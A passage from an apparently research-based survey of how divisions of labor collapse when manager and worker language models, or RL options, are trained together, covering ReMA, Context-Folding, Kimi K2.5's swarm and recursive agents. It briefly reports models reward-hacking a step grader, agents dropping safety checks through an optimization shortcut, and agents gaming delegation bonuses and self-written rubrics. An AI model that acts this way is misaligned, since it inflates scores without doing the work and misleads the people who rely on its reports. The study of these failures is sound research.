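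Length is also a poor guide to which level did the work. The rewrite that gave away the answer 7 used only nine words, while a legitimate rewrite of a word problem, which defined three variables and set out two equations, took about fifty. A twenty-word cap would block the legitimate rewrite and allow the one that gave away the answer. Short contexts, which limit how much text a subagent can read, have the same weakness because a finished answer is very short.

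## Do teams of language models trained together collapse in the same way?

Teams of language models can lose their division of labor in several of the same ways, but the detailed evidence comes mainly from two systems. In ReMA, the worker contributed less and less during training. In Context-Folding, the manager kept delegating but did more of the work itself. In both cases, researchers trained the roles together on an outcome reward, using the GRPO algorithm.

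### How GRPO assigns credit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a language model by comparing several answers to the same question. The model samples a group of $G$ answers, a checker gives each one a reward $R_i$, and the advantage of an answer is its distance from the group average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token of a right answer more likely and every token of a wrong answer less likely.

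GRPO needs no critic, but it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that GRPO penalizes the correct actions in a failed run along with the mistake. In a team that learns only from the final answer, the manager's and worker's messages all get the same advantage.

### A worker that returns blanks

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides mathematical reasoning between two roles. The manager, called the meta-thinking agent, plans and monitors the solution, and the worker, called the reasoning agent, does the detailed calculations. In the multi-turn version, the two alternate until the manager ends the discussion. Both roles run on the same model weights and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each role.

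Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and average test accuracy also improved. But the results depended heavily on the limits on the number and length of turns. With some settings, the model filled a turn with repetitions or began to return empty responses after a few turns.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, traced such responses to an idle worker. One of their test problems was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The manager did the whole calculation itself, overlooked the second E and got $7!/2! = 2520$. The worker returned a blank. The manager then ended the discussion, and the worker gave 2520 as the final answer.

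The correct answer is $7!/(2!\,2!) = 1260$. When the researchers trained the team with their own method, the manager instead asked which letters were repeated, and the worker found both pairs. In other cases, the idle worker summarized or copied the manager's message, which is harder to notice than a blank reply.

### Measuring the worker's influence

Zhang and colleagues measure a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to all the message's tokens in every layer. The influence is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block.

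This measure can detect copied messages as well as blank ones. If the worker repeats the manager's plan, blocking the copy changes little because the model can still read the original. But the measure covers only the next message, so it can miss a result that becomes important later. It also doesn't measure quality, since a confident mistake can influence the next message as much as a useful step.

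Before training, both roles had substantial influence. Under ReMA, the worker's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the manager's grew. The researchers also tried a corrective prompt, which told the manager to leave the final calculation to the worker and told the worker never to give a blank or trivial reply. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, was as follows:

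| Version | Accuracy | Worker's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | Substantial |
| ReMA | 74.4% | Far below the manager's |
| ReMA with corrective prompt | 75.6% | Higher, but still below the untrained level |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4% | Rises during training |

The influence measurements are better evidence of collapse than the scores. The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is three problems, and the corrective prompt gained six. Only the last row differs much from ReMA, by 20 problems.

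Also, the drop to 74.4% may not come from the multi-turn system with shared weights. Wan and colleagues had already published both 75.0% and 74.4% for the same 7-billion-parameter model, but their 74.4% came from single-turn ReMA with a separate copy of the model for each role. Four of the seven benchmark scores that Zhang and colleagues list for ReMA are identical to those earlier results.

### Does dividing by the number of turns explain it?

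Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of ReMA's training objective. The objective divides each run's contribution by its number of turns, $T$, so that long discussions don't count for more than short ones. If $Z$ is what one turn would contribute to the update without this division, the turn's actual contribution is $g = Z/T$.

Their theorem compares a short run and a long run that continue from the same point and earn the same final reward:

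$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{short}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{long}} \rVert} = \frac{T_{\text{long}}}{T_{\text{short}}} \cdot \frac{1}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert Z_{\text{long}} \rVert}{\lVert Z_{\text{short}} \rVert}$$

If runs of 2 and 6 turns have equally large undivided contributions, $\kappa$ is 1, and a turn in the short run has three times as much effect on the model. A turn in the short run has the larger effect as long as $\kappa$ is below 3. Runs with an idle worker had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, so the researchers conclude that the division reinforces idleness.

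The algebra is correct, but it only concerns the size of the update. Zhang and colleagues say that the short run also benefits when both runs fail, because it is penalized less. With a negative advantage, the formula implies the opposite:

| Result of both runs | Advantage | Weight per turn, 2 turns | Weight per turn, 6 turns | Favored run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +0.50 | +0.17 | Short |
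| Wrong | −1 | −0.50 | −0.17 | Long |

Research on dividing by the number of tokens, which works the same way, supports this reading. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that the division punishes shorter wrong answers more than longer ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models produced longer outputs when they trained on wrong answers as well as right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the net effect is shorter responses when accuracy is high and longer ones when it is low. Zhang and colleagues also describe the token version as favoring short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

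The two effects can cancel. Suppose a group contains one right and one wrong run of each length. The short runs contribute +0.50 and −0.50 per turn, and the long runs +0.17 and −0.17, so the update favors neither length. If short runs succeed more often than long ones, the update favors the short ones, but it would do so even without the division. The bias in the theorem appears when short and long runs both succeed and the failures in the group come from some other approach. Whether this bias made ReMA's worker idle therefore depends on which runs failed, which can't be determined from the theorem.

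Shared credit offers a simpler explanation. When a run succeeds, training reinforces the worker's blank reply along with the manager's calculation. A blank reply also barely lowers the reward on problems the manager can solve alone, so the final reward does little to train the worker to contribute. Shared credit would have these effects even without the division, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that removing it helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

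Training can also discourage handoffs because they are more common in failed runs. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied a single model that calls tools such as a code interpreter, trained with a different multi-turn form of GRPO. The paper proves that tool calls receive negative credit overall when failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. If successful runs average 20 such tokens per turn and failed runs average 30, training discourages tool calls, even those that worked.

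That form of GRPO removes a division by length, so it weights every token equally and gives long runs more influence. The resulting bias turned positive credit for tool calls negative in 73.6% of training batches. Delegating to a worker is different from calling a tool, but a manager that delegates more on hard problems could learn to avoid delegating for the same reason.

### Rewarding influence and allowing restarts

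Zhang and colleagues' method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes to ReMA:

1. It removes the division by the number of turns.
2. It adds a bonus for messages that influence the next one. The system hides a message and measures how much less likely the next message becomes. It then averages this over similar messages from other runs, so the bonus depends less on exact wording.
3. It lets the worker discard its own earlier replies and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

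The reward includes the influence and restart terms alongside the outcome, each with a weight of 0.1. Theிprinted formula for influence would reward messages that make no difference. Its sign is presumably a mistake, since the worker's influence rose during training.

The researchers then removed one change at a time from the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
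|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.33% | 50.00% | 57.92% | 42.58% |
| Full method | 20.00% | 62.50% | 65.20% | 52.34% |
| Division by turns kept | 13.33% | 55.00% | 63.64% | 47.85% |
| No influence bonus | 13.33% | 52.50% | 63.38% | 45.31% |
| No restarts | 16.67% | 57.50% | 63.90% | 50.58% |

Removing the influence bonus lowered accuracy the most. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 20.00% and 13.33% is two problems, but the difference is in the same direction on all four benchmarks. The division by turns evidently matters in practice, even if the stated reason for it is partly wrong. These comparisons measure accuracy, not influence, so they don't show how much each change helped keep the worker active.

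The model rarely restarted by itself, so the researchers had GPT-4o write extra training examples in which the worker gets lost and then recovers. Part of the gain could come from these examples.

Scoring every turn for quality was less successful. When Zhang and colleagues added scores from a separate model that grades reasoning steps, training broke down after only 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the models learned to earn high scores without reasoning well.

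Across seven math benchmarks, the average scores were:

| Model size | Untrained team | ReMA | Single model with GRPO | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.63% | 42.62% | 45.70% | 48.07% |
| 7 billion | 50.24% | 51.97% | 55.08% | 58.43% |
| 14 billion | 55.41% | 57.24% | 58.05% | 62.49% |

ReMA improved on the untrained team at every model size, so the idle worker could not be detected from the rising average. ReMA still did worse than a single model trained alone. Its training was also unstable, and the 7-billion-parameter model's reward dropped to zero after 150 steps. Role collapse alone can't explain that drop, because a manager that does all the work should still solve problems.

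### One model that delegates to itself

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which one model is both manager and worker. In the main thread, the model acts as manager and can open a branch with instructions for a subtask, which it then works on in a separate context. When the branch returns, the system removes its intermediate steps and leaves only a short summary in the main thread.

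The model can process 32,768 tokens at a time and open up to ten branches. Sun and colleagues found that an outcome reward alone didn't teach the agent to delegate well, even though delegation should raise the task reward by leaving the main thread more room to finish. The agent did too much token-heavy work in the main thread, and its branches often continued with later parts of the task when they should have returned.

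The study trained a 36-billion-parameter model with either plain GRPO or FoldGRPO, which adds penalties for these habits. The two benchmarks were BrowseComp-Plus, which contains research questions that require searching many documents, and SWE-Bench Verified, which contains real software problems to fix. The finish rate is the share of runs completed within the context limit, and the scope score is the share of branches that kept to their assigned subtask.

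| Benchmark and training | Accuracy | Finish rate | Main thread (tokens) | Scope score | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, untrained | 0.420 | 0.806 | 12,195 | 0.774 | 3.51 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO | 0.567 | 0.738 | 22,285 | 0.762 | 3.88 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, FoldGRPO | 0.620 | 0.935 | 7,752 | 0.895 | 4.98 |
| SWE-Bench, untrained | 0.492 | 0.781 | 47,475 | 0.473 | 3.05 |
| SWE-Bench, GRPO | 0.564 | 0.612 | 48,908 | 0.419 | 3.80 |
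| SWE-Bench, FoldGRPO | 0.580 | 0.962 | 8,885 | 0.754 | 5.90 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, plain GRPO raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points, while the main thread grew by 83% and fewer runs finished. This was a partial collapse. The agent still delegated, and the number of branches didn't fall, but the manager took on more work itself, which a count of branches alone would not have shown.

The SWE-Bench results are less clear. The main thread was already very long before training and grew by only 3% under plain GRPO, so training mostly preserved a poor division of labor. But the finish rate fell sharply, and branches strayed from their subtasks somewhat more often.

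### Making the manager's own work costly

FoldGRPO changes the reward of individual tokens through three penalties:

- Once the main thread fills more than half of the context limit, all its tokens lose 1, except those in turns that open a branch.
- If another model, GPT-5-nano, judges that a branch went beyond its subtask, all the branch's tokens lose 0.2.
- Tokens in a failed tool call lose 1.

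The system keeps each token's total reward between 0 and 1 before it computes the advantage. If four of eight runs succeed, an ordinary token in a successful run has an advantage of +1. A token in an overlong main thread has −1, as if the run had failed. A token in a branch that went beyond its subtask has +0.6, so training still reinforces it, but less strongly. In a failed run the reward is already 0, so the penalties change nothing.

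A deliberation cost penalizes the manager for handing over control, whereas the first of these penalties applies when the manager keeps too much work. Branches became more frequent on both benchmarks, and the main thread shrank to less than half its length under plain GRPO. Some of this improvement is unsurprising because the penalties directly target main-thread length and scope. The finish rate is more independent evidence because none of the penalties target it.

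Accuracy improved much less than the division of labor. The model trained with FoldGRPO solved about 8 more of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and 8 more of the 500 SWE-Bench problems than the one trained with plain GRPO. The outcome reward produced most of the accuracy gain, including in runs where the manager did more than its share of the work.

Sun and colleagues also trained a flat agent that kept everything in a single context of 327,680 tokens. It scored 0.540 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.574 on SWE-Bench. The partly collapsed agent, with a context one tenth the size, scored higher on the first benchmark and slightly lower on the second.

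### What later experiments found

A model may not delegate even before training. *TreeFlex* (2026) reran the folding agent with its published prompt on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and only 2 of 1,500 SWE-Bench runs opened a branch. Nearly all the runs hit the context limit. Training raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points, mostly by teaching the agent to finish in time. Plain GRPO had lowered the finish rate in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but their agent finished 78% of its runs before training, compared with 4% for the *TreeFlex* agent.

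TreeFlex then used a prompt instructing the manager to delegate in small steps. After training, the share of runs that solved the problem and formally finished rose from 31.5% to 40.8%. The share that solved it without formally finishing fell from 18.1% to 4.4%, so the agent solved fewer problems in total. The training reward required the manager to declare the task finished, while the test checked only whether the code worked.

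Later comparisons with FoldGRPO need care because some omit its penalties. The FoldGRPO baseline in *SCAD* (2026) omits them, so it lacks the part of the method that protects the roles. A tendency not to delegate has also appeared in Kimi K2.5, whose developers call it serial collapse, and *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) offers a delegation bonus for models that seldom delegate.

After training, a model can also keep writing plans without following them. *Plan Before Search* (2026) trained small models to write a list of sub-questions before searching for information. One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, kept producing the required format, but its reasoning had no connection to the sub-questions. Other models failed in different ways under the same rewards and settings, so the reward alone doesn't determine how a model fails.

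In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) found that agents nearly stopped checking for dangers to their partners as their team's score became perfect. The agents played a game in which each had to avoid a hidden unsafe option. Only an agent's partner could uncover that option, by paying a small cost, and then post a warning. After an optimizer called GEPA rewrote the prompt of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the score, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents paid to uncover the option fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

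The agents had learned a shortcut. In the games used for optimization, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so they could avoid it without help. When Malenfant broke this pattern, success dropped to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it dropped to zero. The agents were equals rather than manager and worker, but the experiment shows that optimizing for an outcome can remove a handoff by changing only the prompt, not the model weights, if the training tasks make the handoff unnecessary.

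### What is different about language models

ReMA's manager did the worker's calculations, much as a manager with one-step options picks every action. In Context-Folding, the branches that failed to return resemble options that run too long, so one agent tended toward both extremes. However, the gradient that shortens options in option-critic can't be the cause, because neither system learns a separate termination function.

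*Shared weights* also change how the roles learn. When ReMA's worker produces little text, the manager's messages still train the network they share. The worker therefore doesn't end up undertrained the way a neglected option does, or the way a subagent with its own weights can when another subagent dominates. Instead, the model's behavior under the worker's prompt changes, which may be why a better prompt restored some of the worker's influence.

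Many teams use this design. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses one model as the planner and several workers, while *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) trains separate policies for its main agent and subagent. Researchers disagree about whether sharing weights helps. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) reports "role confusion" when one set of weights had to learn both planning and precise actions. That comparison did not include joint training with separate weights, so it can't show whether sharing weights caused the confusion.

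*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) argues for sharing weights between roles. Its system translates a written task into a formal planning problem. One role drafts the problem, another judges it and a third repairs it. If the weights are mostly shared, an update that raises the drafter's reward will usually also affect the other two roles. A theorem shows that this leaves the drafter less room to exploit its own reward, under simplifying assumptions about the gradients. But the theorem doesn't rule out all the roles drifting together. The paper also warns that a strong repairer can hide poor drafts, because the final result looks the same whether the draft was good or bad.

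Separate weights don't guarantee a good division of labor either. In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, the manager and worker were separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. The manager could break up the problem, rewrite it or pass it on unchanged. It soon passed on almost every problem unchanged, leaving the worker to solve them alone. The researchers think this was the easiest way for such a small model to avoid penalties for badly formatted output. An 8-billion-parameter manager instead learned to adjust its choice to the problem's difficulty.

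Pretraining makes it easy for one role to take over another's work. In FeUdal Networks, the manager can't move the agent itself, and a new worker has to learn how to move before it is useful. A language model, by contrast, can already solve many math problems before team training begins, whichever role it has, so a manager can take over the calculation without learning a new skill.

Text handoffs allow that habit. ReMA's manager can write out the whole solution, like a refiner that puts the answer into its rewritten question, whereas a FeUdal Networks manager can send only a direction.

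## Does freezing one level, or rewarding each level separately, preserve the roles?

Freezing a level prevents it from drifting into the other level's role, and rewarding each level for its own role reduces the incentive to drift. Both remedies have worked in some experiments. But a frozen worker limits what the whole hierarchy can achieve, and separate rewards require a reliable way to score each subtask.

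### The moving target

Both remedies also help with non-stationarity, which makes the manager's stored experience outdated as the worker changes. For example, the manager might have set cell 10 of a corridor as the goal when the worker was still unskilled and reached only cell 4.

HIRO, which Nachum, Gu and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewrites such records. For each stored stretch of ten steps, it compares ten possible orders, including the original one and one that matches where the agent actually went. It keeps the order that best explains the recorded actions, given how the worker behaves now:

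$$\tilde{g} = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, g_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the recorded action in state $s_i$, $\mu(s_i, g_i)$ is the action the current worker would take there, and $g_i$ is the order $g$ adjusted for the distance the agent has already covered.

*Hierarchical Actor-Critic* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2017) instead trains the manager as if the worker were already competent. It replaces the manager's order with the state the worker reached, so the record becomes "ordered to cell 4, arrived at cell 4".

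The two methods differ when the current worker has a consistent fault, such as always walking two cells too far. If the worker ended at cell 4, HIRO would rewrite the order as cell 2, because that order makes the current worker walk to cell 4. Hierarchical Actor-Critic would write cell 4, because a competent worker given that order would stop there. HIRO's order becomes outdated as the worker improves, so HIRO has to relabel the record each time it uses it. The order Hierarchical Actor-Critic writes will become accurate if the worker learns its job. To keep the manager from ordering cells the worker can't reach in the meantime, Hierarchical Actor-Critic sometimes has the worker attempt an order without random exploration, and penalizes the manager if the worker misses.

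Relabeling makes the manager's experience usable, but in both methods the division of labor comes mainly from the worker's own reward for reaching its goal.

### The case against frozen skills

Freezing the worker keeps the effect of each order the same throughout training. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2020) argues against freezing, because skills learned on earlier tasks can be poor for a new one, and a manager that can only choose among them can't improve them. If a frozen worker gets through a door 90% of the time, and a task has three doors and allows no retries, the team can't succeed more than 73% of the time, however good the manager is.

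The HiPPO method therefore keeps training the skills and the manager together on the new task. It learns only from fresh experience, so outdated orders don't accumulate. The manager also runs each skill for a random number of steps, which rules out one-step options. But all levels learn from the task reward, so one skill can still learn the whole task.

### A worker that had learned first

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen worker with one that kept learning. The worker was a sequence model trained to predict expert agents' next actions. The experts either moved on a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and they visited colored locations in a certain order. The training data included no rewards and no labels for the experts' goals.

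The manager, which they call a metacontroller, steers the model by changing its internal activations. A switching unit determines when the instruction changes:

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

Here $z_t$ is the current instruction and $\tilde{z}_t$ is a newly proposed one. The old instruction stays when $\beta_t$ is near 0, and the new one replaces it when $\beta_t$ is near 1. The metacontroller was trained to help the model predict the experts' actions, with a penalty on the amount of information in its instructions.

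With a frozen worker and a suitable penalty, the metacontroller changed its instruction almost exactly when the expert headed for a new location, although the training data didn't mark these moments. When the worker learned too, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning, which amounts to using a single option for the whole task.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already represented the experts' subgoals, so a little extra information at each boundary greatly improved its predictions. This advantage disappeared when both levels learned, possibly because the metacontroller receives the entire recorded path during this stage. It could encode the whole route in its first instruction, and a worker that is still training could learn to decode it.

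The researchers then trained a new manager on longer tasks with a single reward for completing the whole sequence, keeping everything else frozen. The version with the pretrained, frozen worker reached a high success rate, while the co-trained version's rate stayed close to zero. Fine-tuning the sequence model directly also failed, because sampling one action at a time solved the task only about once in a million attempts.

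In another comparison, the metacontroller had to issue a new instruction at every step. This version succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve with reinforcement learning. One-step options can therefore hurt performance badly when rewards are this rare, even though they do almost no harm in the four-room grid.

The reinforcement learning test doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the co-trained worker had also skipped pretraining. The co-training stage used no task reward, so its collapse differs from option-critic's. This collapse does show that joint training can lose the boundaries between subtasks even without that reward.

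### Frozen subagents and serial collapse

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a language model with an "agent swarm", in which an orchestrator learns to create subagents and run them in parallel. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports as observations from its environment. The developers froze the subagents to avoid unstable training and unclear credit, since a correct final answer doesn't mean that every subagent did well.

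Freezing doesn't remove the orchestrator's option of doing all the work itself. The developers call this *serial collapse*, a local optimum in which the orchestrator behaves like a single agent. They counter it with a three-part reward:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

$r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ rewards the quality of the final result. Without $r_{\text{finish}}$, the orchestrator could earn reward by launching many useless subagents. Even with it, the orchestrator could earn some reward by giving them trivial subtasks. The developers therefore reduce the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so only the final result counts by the end.

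They also limit the number of *critical steps*, which measure how long a run takes when subagents work in parallel:

$$\text{Critical steps} = \sum_t \Bigl(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Bigr)$$

In each stage $t$, the formula adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose a task consists of three independent jobs of five steps each, and launching a group of subagents takes the orchestrator one step:

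| How the team does the work | Critical steps |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator does all three jobs | 15 |
| Three subagents work one after another | 18 |
| Two subagents work in parallel, one with two jobs | 11 |
| Three subagents work in parallel | 6 |
| Six subagents work in parallel, with every job done twice | 6 |

A tight limit favors a balanced split over both serial collapse and a dominant subagent, but it doesn't discourage duplicate work, as the last row shows. The developers also trained on tasks that one agent could hardly finish within its step limits. Delegation then improves the outcome itself, so the orchestrator is still rewarded for delegating after the bonuses end.

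The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, against 60.6% for a single Kimi K2.5 agent. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, it scored 79.0% against 72.7%. These comparisons show that the complete system works. The developers name serial collapse as a problem, but they published no tests that remove either the freezing or the parallel reward (ablations). Zhang also notes that the public material is not detailed enough to reproduce the method.

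Parallel work isn't always well divided. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured the average number of subagents running at once and the time saved compared with running the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but didn't save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) raises another objection to freezing. If the newly trained model later serves as both orchestrator and subagent, the orchestrator gets subagents it never trained with. Keeping the old subagents would avoid this mismatch, but they wouldn't benefit from the new training.

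### Training the planner alone

*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* directly compares freezing with joint training in a team of agents that operates websites. A planner sets subgoals, an actor clicks and types, and a memory manager retrieves useful examples. A vision-language model scores each completed run, and every planner decision in that run receives that score.

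The researchers trained only the planner, only the actor, or both with shared weights, and measured success on four sites:

| Site | Only the planner learned | Only the actor learned | Both learned, with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Google Maps | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Coursera | 38.1% | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| Allrecipes | 28.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% |

With the actor frozen and only the planner trained, the system solved 81 of 169 test tasks across the four sites, compared with 68 after joint training. It solved eight more tasks on Amazon and seven more on Allrecipes, the same number on Google Maps, and two fewer on Coursera. Each site has only 41 to 45 tasks.

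The researchers attribute the difference to role confusion, but success rates alone can't show that the roles broke down. Competing updates to the shared weights could have made the model worse at both jobs while each role still did only its own job. The researchers say that separate weights with alternating updates might help, but would take about twice the resources to train.

Their results also suggest that a small, frozen actor limits success, although improving the planner helped more. When they replaced one component at a time with larger models, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, with a slope of 16.0 for the planner and 12.0 for the actor. However, using a larger model isn't the same as training it further, and the team solved only 67 tasks when the actor alone was trained.

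### Separate rewards in NetHack

Under feudal reward hiding, a worker earns reward only for carrying out its manager's orders. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) gave each option its own fixed reward and trained all the options and the manager together. They tested this on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a good run can last tens of thousands of steps.

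One option earned reward for increases in the game score and the other for increases in the character's health. The manager earned reward only for the score. It also chose how long each option would run, from 1 to 128 steps, so no termination function could drift toward one-step options.

The health option shows why separate rewards help. Fighting earns points but reduces health, and recovering takes many steps that earn no points. A worker trained only on the score gets little immediate reward for recovering. The health option is rewarded directly for recovering, while the manager learns when recovering will lead to more points later. Each option's value estimate also assumes that the option keeps running, so the option gets no credit for what other options do after it stops.

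Henaff and colleagues compared this design with three others over 30 billion steps:

| Agent | Rewards | Result in NetHack |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Score | Baseline |
| Flat | Score and health combined | Similar to the baseline |
| Hierarchy | Score for every level | Similar to the baseline |
| Hierarchy | Separate rewards for the options | Clearly better and still improving |

Like HiPPO, the third agent trains every level on the task reward. Neither its hierarchy nor the second agent's extra reward was enough alone. The combined reward may even have discouraged the flat agent from fighting, because fighting reduces health.

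The same pattern appeared in a maze where the agent had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. The hierarchy whose options were rewarded for moving in particular directions succeeded about 70% of the time, while the other agents stayed at zero. In simpler mazes, flat agents did just as well as the hierarchy.

The researchers also inspected the options' behavior and found that the options pursued their own rewards in visibly different ways and that the manager chose between them according to the situation. This is more direct evidence of a working division of labor than the score. All the policies shared one network and still behaved differently, so shared weights don't make collapse inevitable. But the designers had to know in advance that health would be useful, because the method doesn't discover such rewards.

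### Recursive agents that all learn

Language-model teams often create their subtasks during a run, so designers can't write a reward for each one in advance. *Recursive Agent Optimization* handles this by scoring every agent on the task it received. An agent can create copies of itself for subtasks, and those copies can create more. All agents in the resulting tree share one set of weights, and training updates them all.

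An agent with task $X$ and subagents $C(X)$ earns

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{|C(X)|} \sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

Here $s$ is a success score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the delegation bonus, which is zero for an agent without subagents. If $\lambda = 0.4$ and an agent succeeds along with three of its four subagents, the agent earns $1 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 1.3$.

An agent's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the top-level agents in other attempts at the same task. Suppose one of three other attempts succeeded, so this average is 0.33. With $\lambda = 0$, a subagent that solves its subtask gets an advantage of +0.67 even if its own team fails, while the failed top-level agent gets −0.33. Under a shared outcome reward, both would get −0.33, and training would discourage the subagent's good work.

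The researchers tested this on TextCraft-Synth, where an agent crafts an item from ingredients that it may have to craft first. They compared it with a single agent that had its own reinforcement learning:

| Setting | Single agent | Recursive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Short context, all tasks | 24% | 95% |
| Long context, all tasks | 73% | 96% |
| Long context, hard tasks | 20% | 88% |

The long-context results matter most for the division of labor. With a short context, agents have to delegate because one agent can't hold the whole task. In the long-context runs, one agent had enough room for the whole task in both training and testing, but the recursive agents kept delegating and created deeper trees for harder tasks. These runs had no delegation bonus ($\lambda = 0$).

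This is the strongest evidence here that joint training doesn't have to end in collapse, but it has limits. The subtasks were mostly smaller versions of the original task, so the model didn't need very different skills as manager and worker. A program could also check whether each subtask had succeeded, which is rarely possible in everyday work.

### Which parts of the reward mattered?

The researchers also gave every subagent the top-level agent's reward instead of its own. They separately removed a weighting that gives each level of the tree the same total influence on training. If a batch contains 10 top-level runs and 90 subagent runs, this weighting counts each top-level run nine times as much as each subagent run. The success rates were:

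| Reward for subagents | Equal influence for each level | No such weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Success on their own subtasks | 89% | 75% |
| Success of the top-level agent | 79% | 61% |

Separate rewards added 10 to 14 percentage points, and the weighting added 14 to 18. Balancing the levels therefore mattered at least as much as scoring them separately. Agents that shared only the top-level reward still learned to solve most tasks. These figures don't measure how the agents divided the work.

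The form of the delegation bonus mattered too. When the bonus grew with the *number* of successful subagents, agents launched many of them on easy and unnecessary subtasks, and success rates dropped sharply after 40 training steps. Using the *share* of subagents that succeeded prevented this, because launching more subagents doesn't increase the share once all succeed. But an agent still gets the full bonus for delegating a single trivial subtask if the subagent succeeds, so the formula rewards successful delegation more than useful delegation.

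On Oolong-Real, a test with questions about very long transcripts of role-playing games, the top-level agent temporarily stopped splitting the text among subagents. Between about steps 40 and 80, it printed the entire transcript into its own context, which overflowed. It later returned to splitting the text. The overflow directly lowered the task reward, so training could correct the habit. The training signal is less clear when a manager takes over work it can handle.

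On Oolong-Real, the recursive agents earned an average reward of 0.320, compared with 0.203 for the single agent. On DeepDive, a set of web research questions, they solved 40% of the 50 tested, while the single agent solved 24%. No program could check the subtasks in these two tests, so another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged them.

### Agents that write their own tests

Using a judge for every subagent is expensive, and the judge may not distinguish barely adequate work from good work. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the manager writes a *rubric*, a short list of weighted success criteria, before a subagent starts. The same model later scores the subagent's work against the rubric. The subagent's reward is the weighted score, or zero if it didn't complete its subtask. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the scores are 1, 1 and 0.5,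 the reward for a completed subtask is 0.9.

This design uses the same weights to write the rubric, do the work and grade the result. Lyu and colleagues argue that this makes it unsafe to train the rubric writer on the task reward, because the writer and solver could adapt to each other in ways that raise rubric scores without improving the work.

They train the rubric writer against outside evidence instead. The system makes several attempts at the same subtask, and a program or an external judge decides which ones succeeded. For each pair with a successful attempt $i$ and a failed attempt $j$, the loss is

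$$\max(0,\; \delta - s_i + s_j)$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the rubric scores and $\delta$ is the required gap between them. With a required gap of 0.2, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give no loss, while a lenient rubric that gives both attempts 1.0 has a loss of 0.2. Raising every score by the same amount never reduces the loss, so the writer gains nothing by making the rubric more lenient overall.

Delegation also has its own reward. If the whole task succeeds, a delegation earns the share of the tree's leaves (agents that create no subagents) that are below it. For example, a delegation with six of a solved tree's eight leaves below it earns 0.75. This discourages trivial handoffs, but a manager that passes its entire task to one subagent earns the full reward of 1. The formula therefore allows an idle manager, like the small model in ReMA that passed problems on unchanged.

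The tests used TextCraft-Synth and TextWorld-Sync, a text game whose tasks involve shared resources and steps that depend on one another. Average success over three random seeds was:

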